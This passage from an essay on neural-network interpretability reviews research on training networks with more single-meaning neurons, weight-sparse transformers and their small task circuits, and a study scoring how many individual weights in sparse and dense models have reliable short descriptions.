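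Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger studied the question in very small networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). They found that training could reach several solutions with about the same loss, some with far more single-meaning neurons than others. Starting the neurons with negative biases favored the solutions with more single-meaning neurons, since a neuron with a negative bias doesn't activate on inputs that match its weights only weakly. Adding neurons also helped, but the network then needed more computation to run. Nicholas Schiefer had also co-written the toy models paper, so that work had clearly not stopped him from looking for ways to train networks with more single-meaning neurons.

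Anthropic later gave up on changes to the architecture after finding that training can favor neurons with two meanings. That finding is a good reason not to expect every neuron to have one meaning, but a weaker reason to reject partial improvements. Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that ordinary changes to a network's design can make neurons much easier to interpret. Partial improvements seemed inadequate mainly because the goal was a complete list of features, and the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn turned out to be incomplete too. If the research was misdirected, it was more because of that goal than because of the toy model, although the same paper promoted both.

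### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, returned to the idea at OpenAI, but limited how many connections the network has instead of how many neurons are active. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually zeroing more entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each location.

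They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same overall loss. Part of this gap may come from the choice of units, which included coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits in a dense model when they avoided such coordinates.

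The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Using a mechanism to predict a mistake is better evidence of understanding than a low reconstruction error.

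However, Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Training is also extremely inefficient. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and hardware that cannot skip the zeros has to process them all. The researchers struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

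Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. The sparse model's network connects these latents, whereas ordinary dictionaries have no such network, but the results are preliminary. Weight-sparse training is an odd example of research that the toy model held back, both because the bridges resemble sparse autoencoders and because Gao and colleagues cite superposition as a possible reason why dense models are hard to read.

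### How much of a sparse model people can read

A small circuit found for one task does not show whether each connection has a clear role outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in the MLP layers. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each a rule for when the weight matters.

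To score a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so this rule scores 0.8, above the passing mark of 0.75. Rules that applied to more than half of all tokens did not count.

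When rules had to hold reliably on ten new samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed. The fairest comparison is between two models by Drori (2026) with the same architecture, one sparse and one dense, in which 9.6% and 1.5% passed, respectively. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% passed, although 12.0% had passed on the text used to write the rules.

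Weight sparsity clearly helped, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best case still had no reliable short description. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. More work on readable models in 2023 and 2024 might have brought these results sooner, but the results do not suggest that researchers missed an easy route to understanding large models.
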